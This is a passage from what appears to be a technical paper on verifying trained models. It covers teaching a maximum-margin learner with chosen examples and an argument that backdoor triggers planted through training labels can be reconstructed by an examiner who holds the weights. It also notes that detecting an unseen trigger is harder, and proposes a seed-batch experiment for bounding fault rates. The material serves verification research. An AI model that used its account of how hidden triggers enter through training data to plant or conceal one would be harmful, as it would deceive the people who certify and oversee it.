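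The theorem assumes random examples from a symmetric distribution, but a developer can add ties to the training data. A developer who knows the learner well may also need only a few carefully chosen examples. György and colleagues show that for any linear rule on d bits, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples leads a maximum-margin learner to exactly that rule, or at most 130 examples for two 32-bit numbers. If the developer could prove that training had reached the maximum-margin solution, the model would need no further tests. But gradient descent approaches this solution very slowly, and the same few examples would probably teach a multilayer network very little.

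### Behaviour that enters through training data

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) makes a different argument, that there are limits on what somebody can deliberately teach a model. It considers a hidden condition that triggers unwanted behaviour and reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. If training installs the condition, the training procedure is an efficient method of learning it from examples, so a condition that no efficient method can learn cannot be installed this way.

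It also follows that an examiner can reconstruct any condition that training installed, to about the same accuracy, if the examiner has the model's weights and as many representative, correctly labelled observations of the condition as the training used. The argument doesn't cover deviations that somebody writes directly into the weights.

This excludes some of the hardest deviations from H, but not the block deceivers, because a fixed pattern on chosen bits is easy to learn from examples that contain it. Kaneko also limits the result to reconstructing a condition, which is a different task from detecting that one exists. A certifier that has never observed the trigger has nothing to reconstruct it from and still has to find an input that activates it.

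### Measuring a smaller hypothesis class

None of these arguments identifies a set of functions small enough to certify against. A developer could instead gather evidence about a particular training procedure, on a task small enough to check exhaustively:

1. Train a batch of models that differ only in their random seeds, and record every error.
2. Choose a short list of tests that exposes all the faulty models in the batch.
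3. Train a fresh batch and count the faulty models that pass the list.

If all the errors follow a limited set of recurring patterns, the test list should work on new models too. Suppose N new models pass it and exhaustive checks find no fault in any of them. The developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/N of the models that pass are faulty. That limit is 2% with 150 models, and lowering it to one in a million would take about three million models.

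A simple version of this experiment fails on the 10-bit addition models. No two of the ten faulty models get the same held-out example wrong, so each one correctly answers every held-out example that the other nine got wrong. Knowing where earlier models failed therefore doesn't help expose errors in the next.

Success on short inputs would not show that the tests work for longer ones, which cannot be checked exhaustively. The developer would also need to show that the list of tests stops growing, or grows slowly and predictably, as inputs get longer. The evidence would apply only to the architecture, data and training method in the experiment, and not to a model that somebody had altered afterwards. Even the successful histogram repair supports only a weak claim by this standard, because with five correct models out of five, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than 45% of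 models trained in the same way are faulty.
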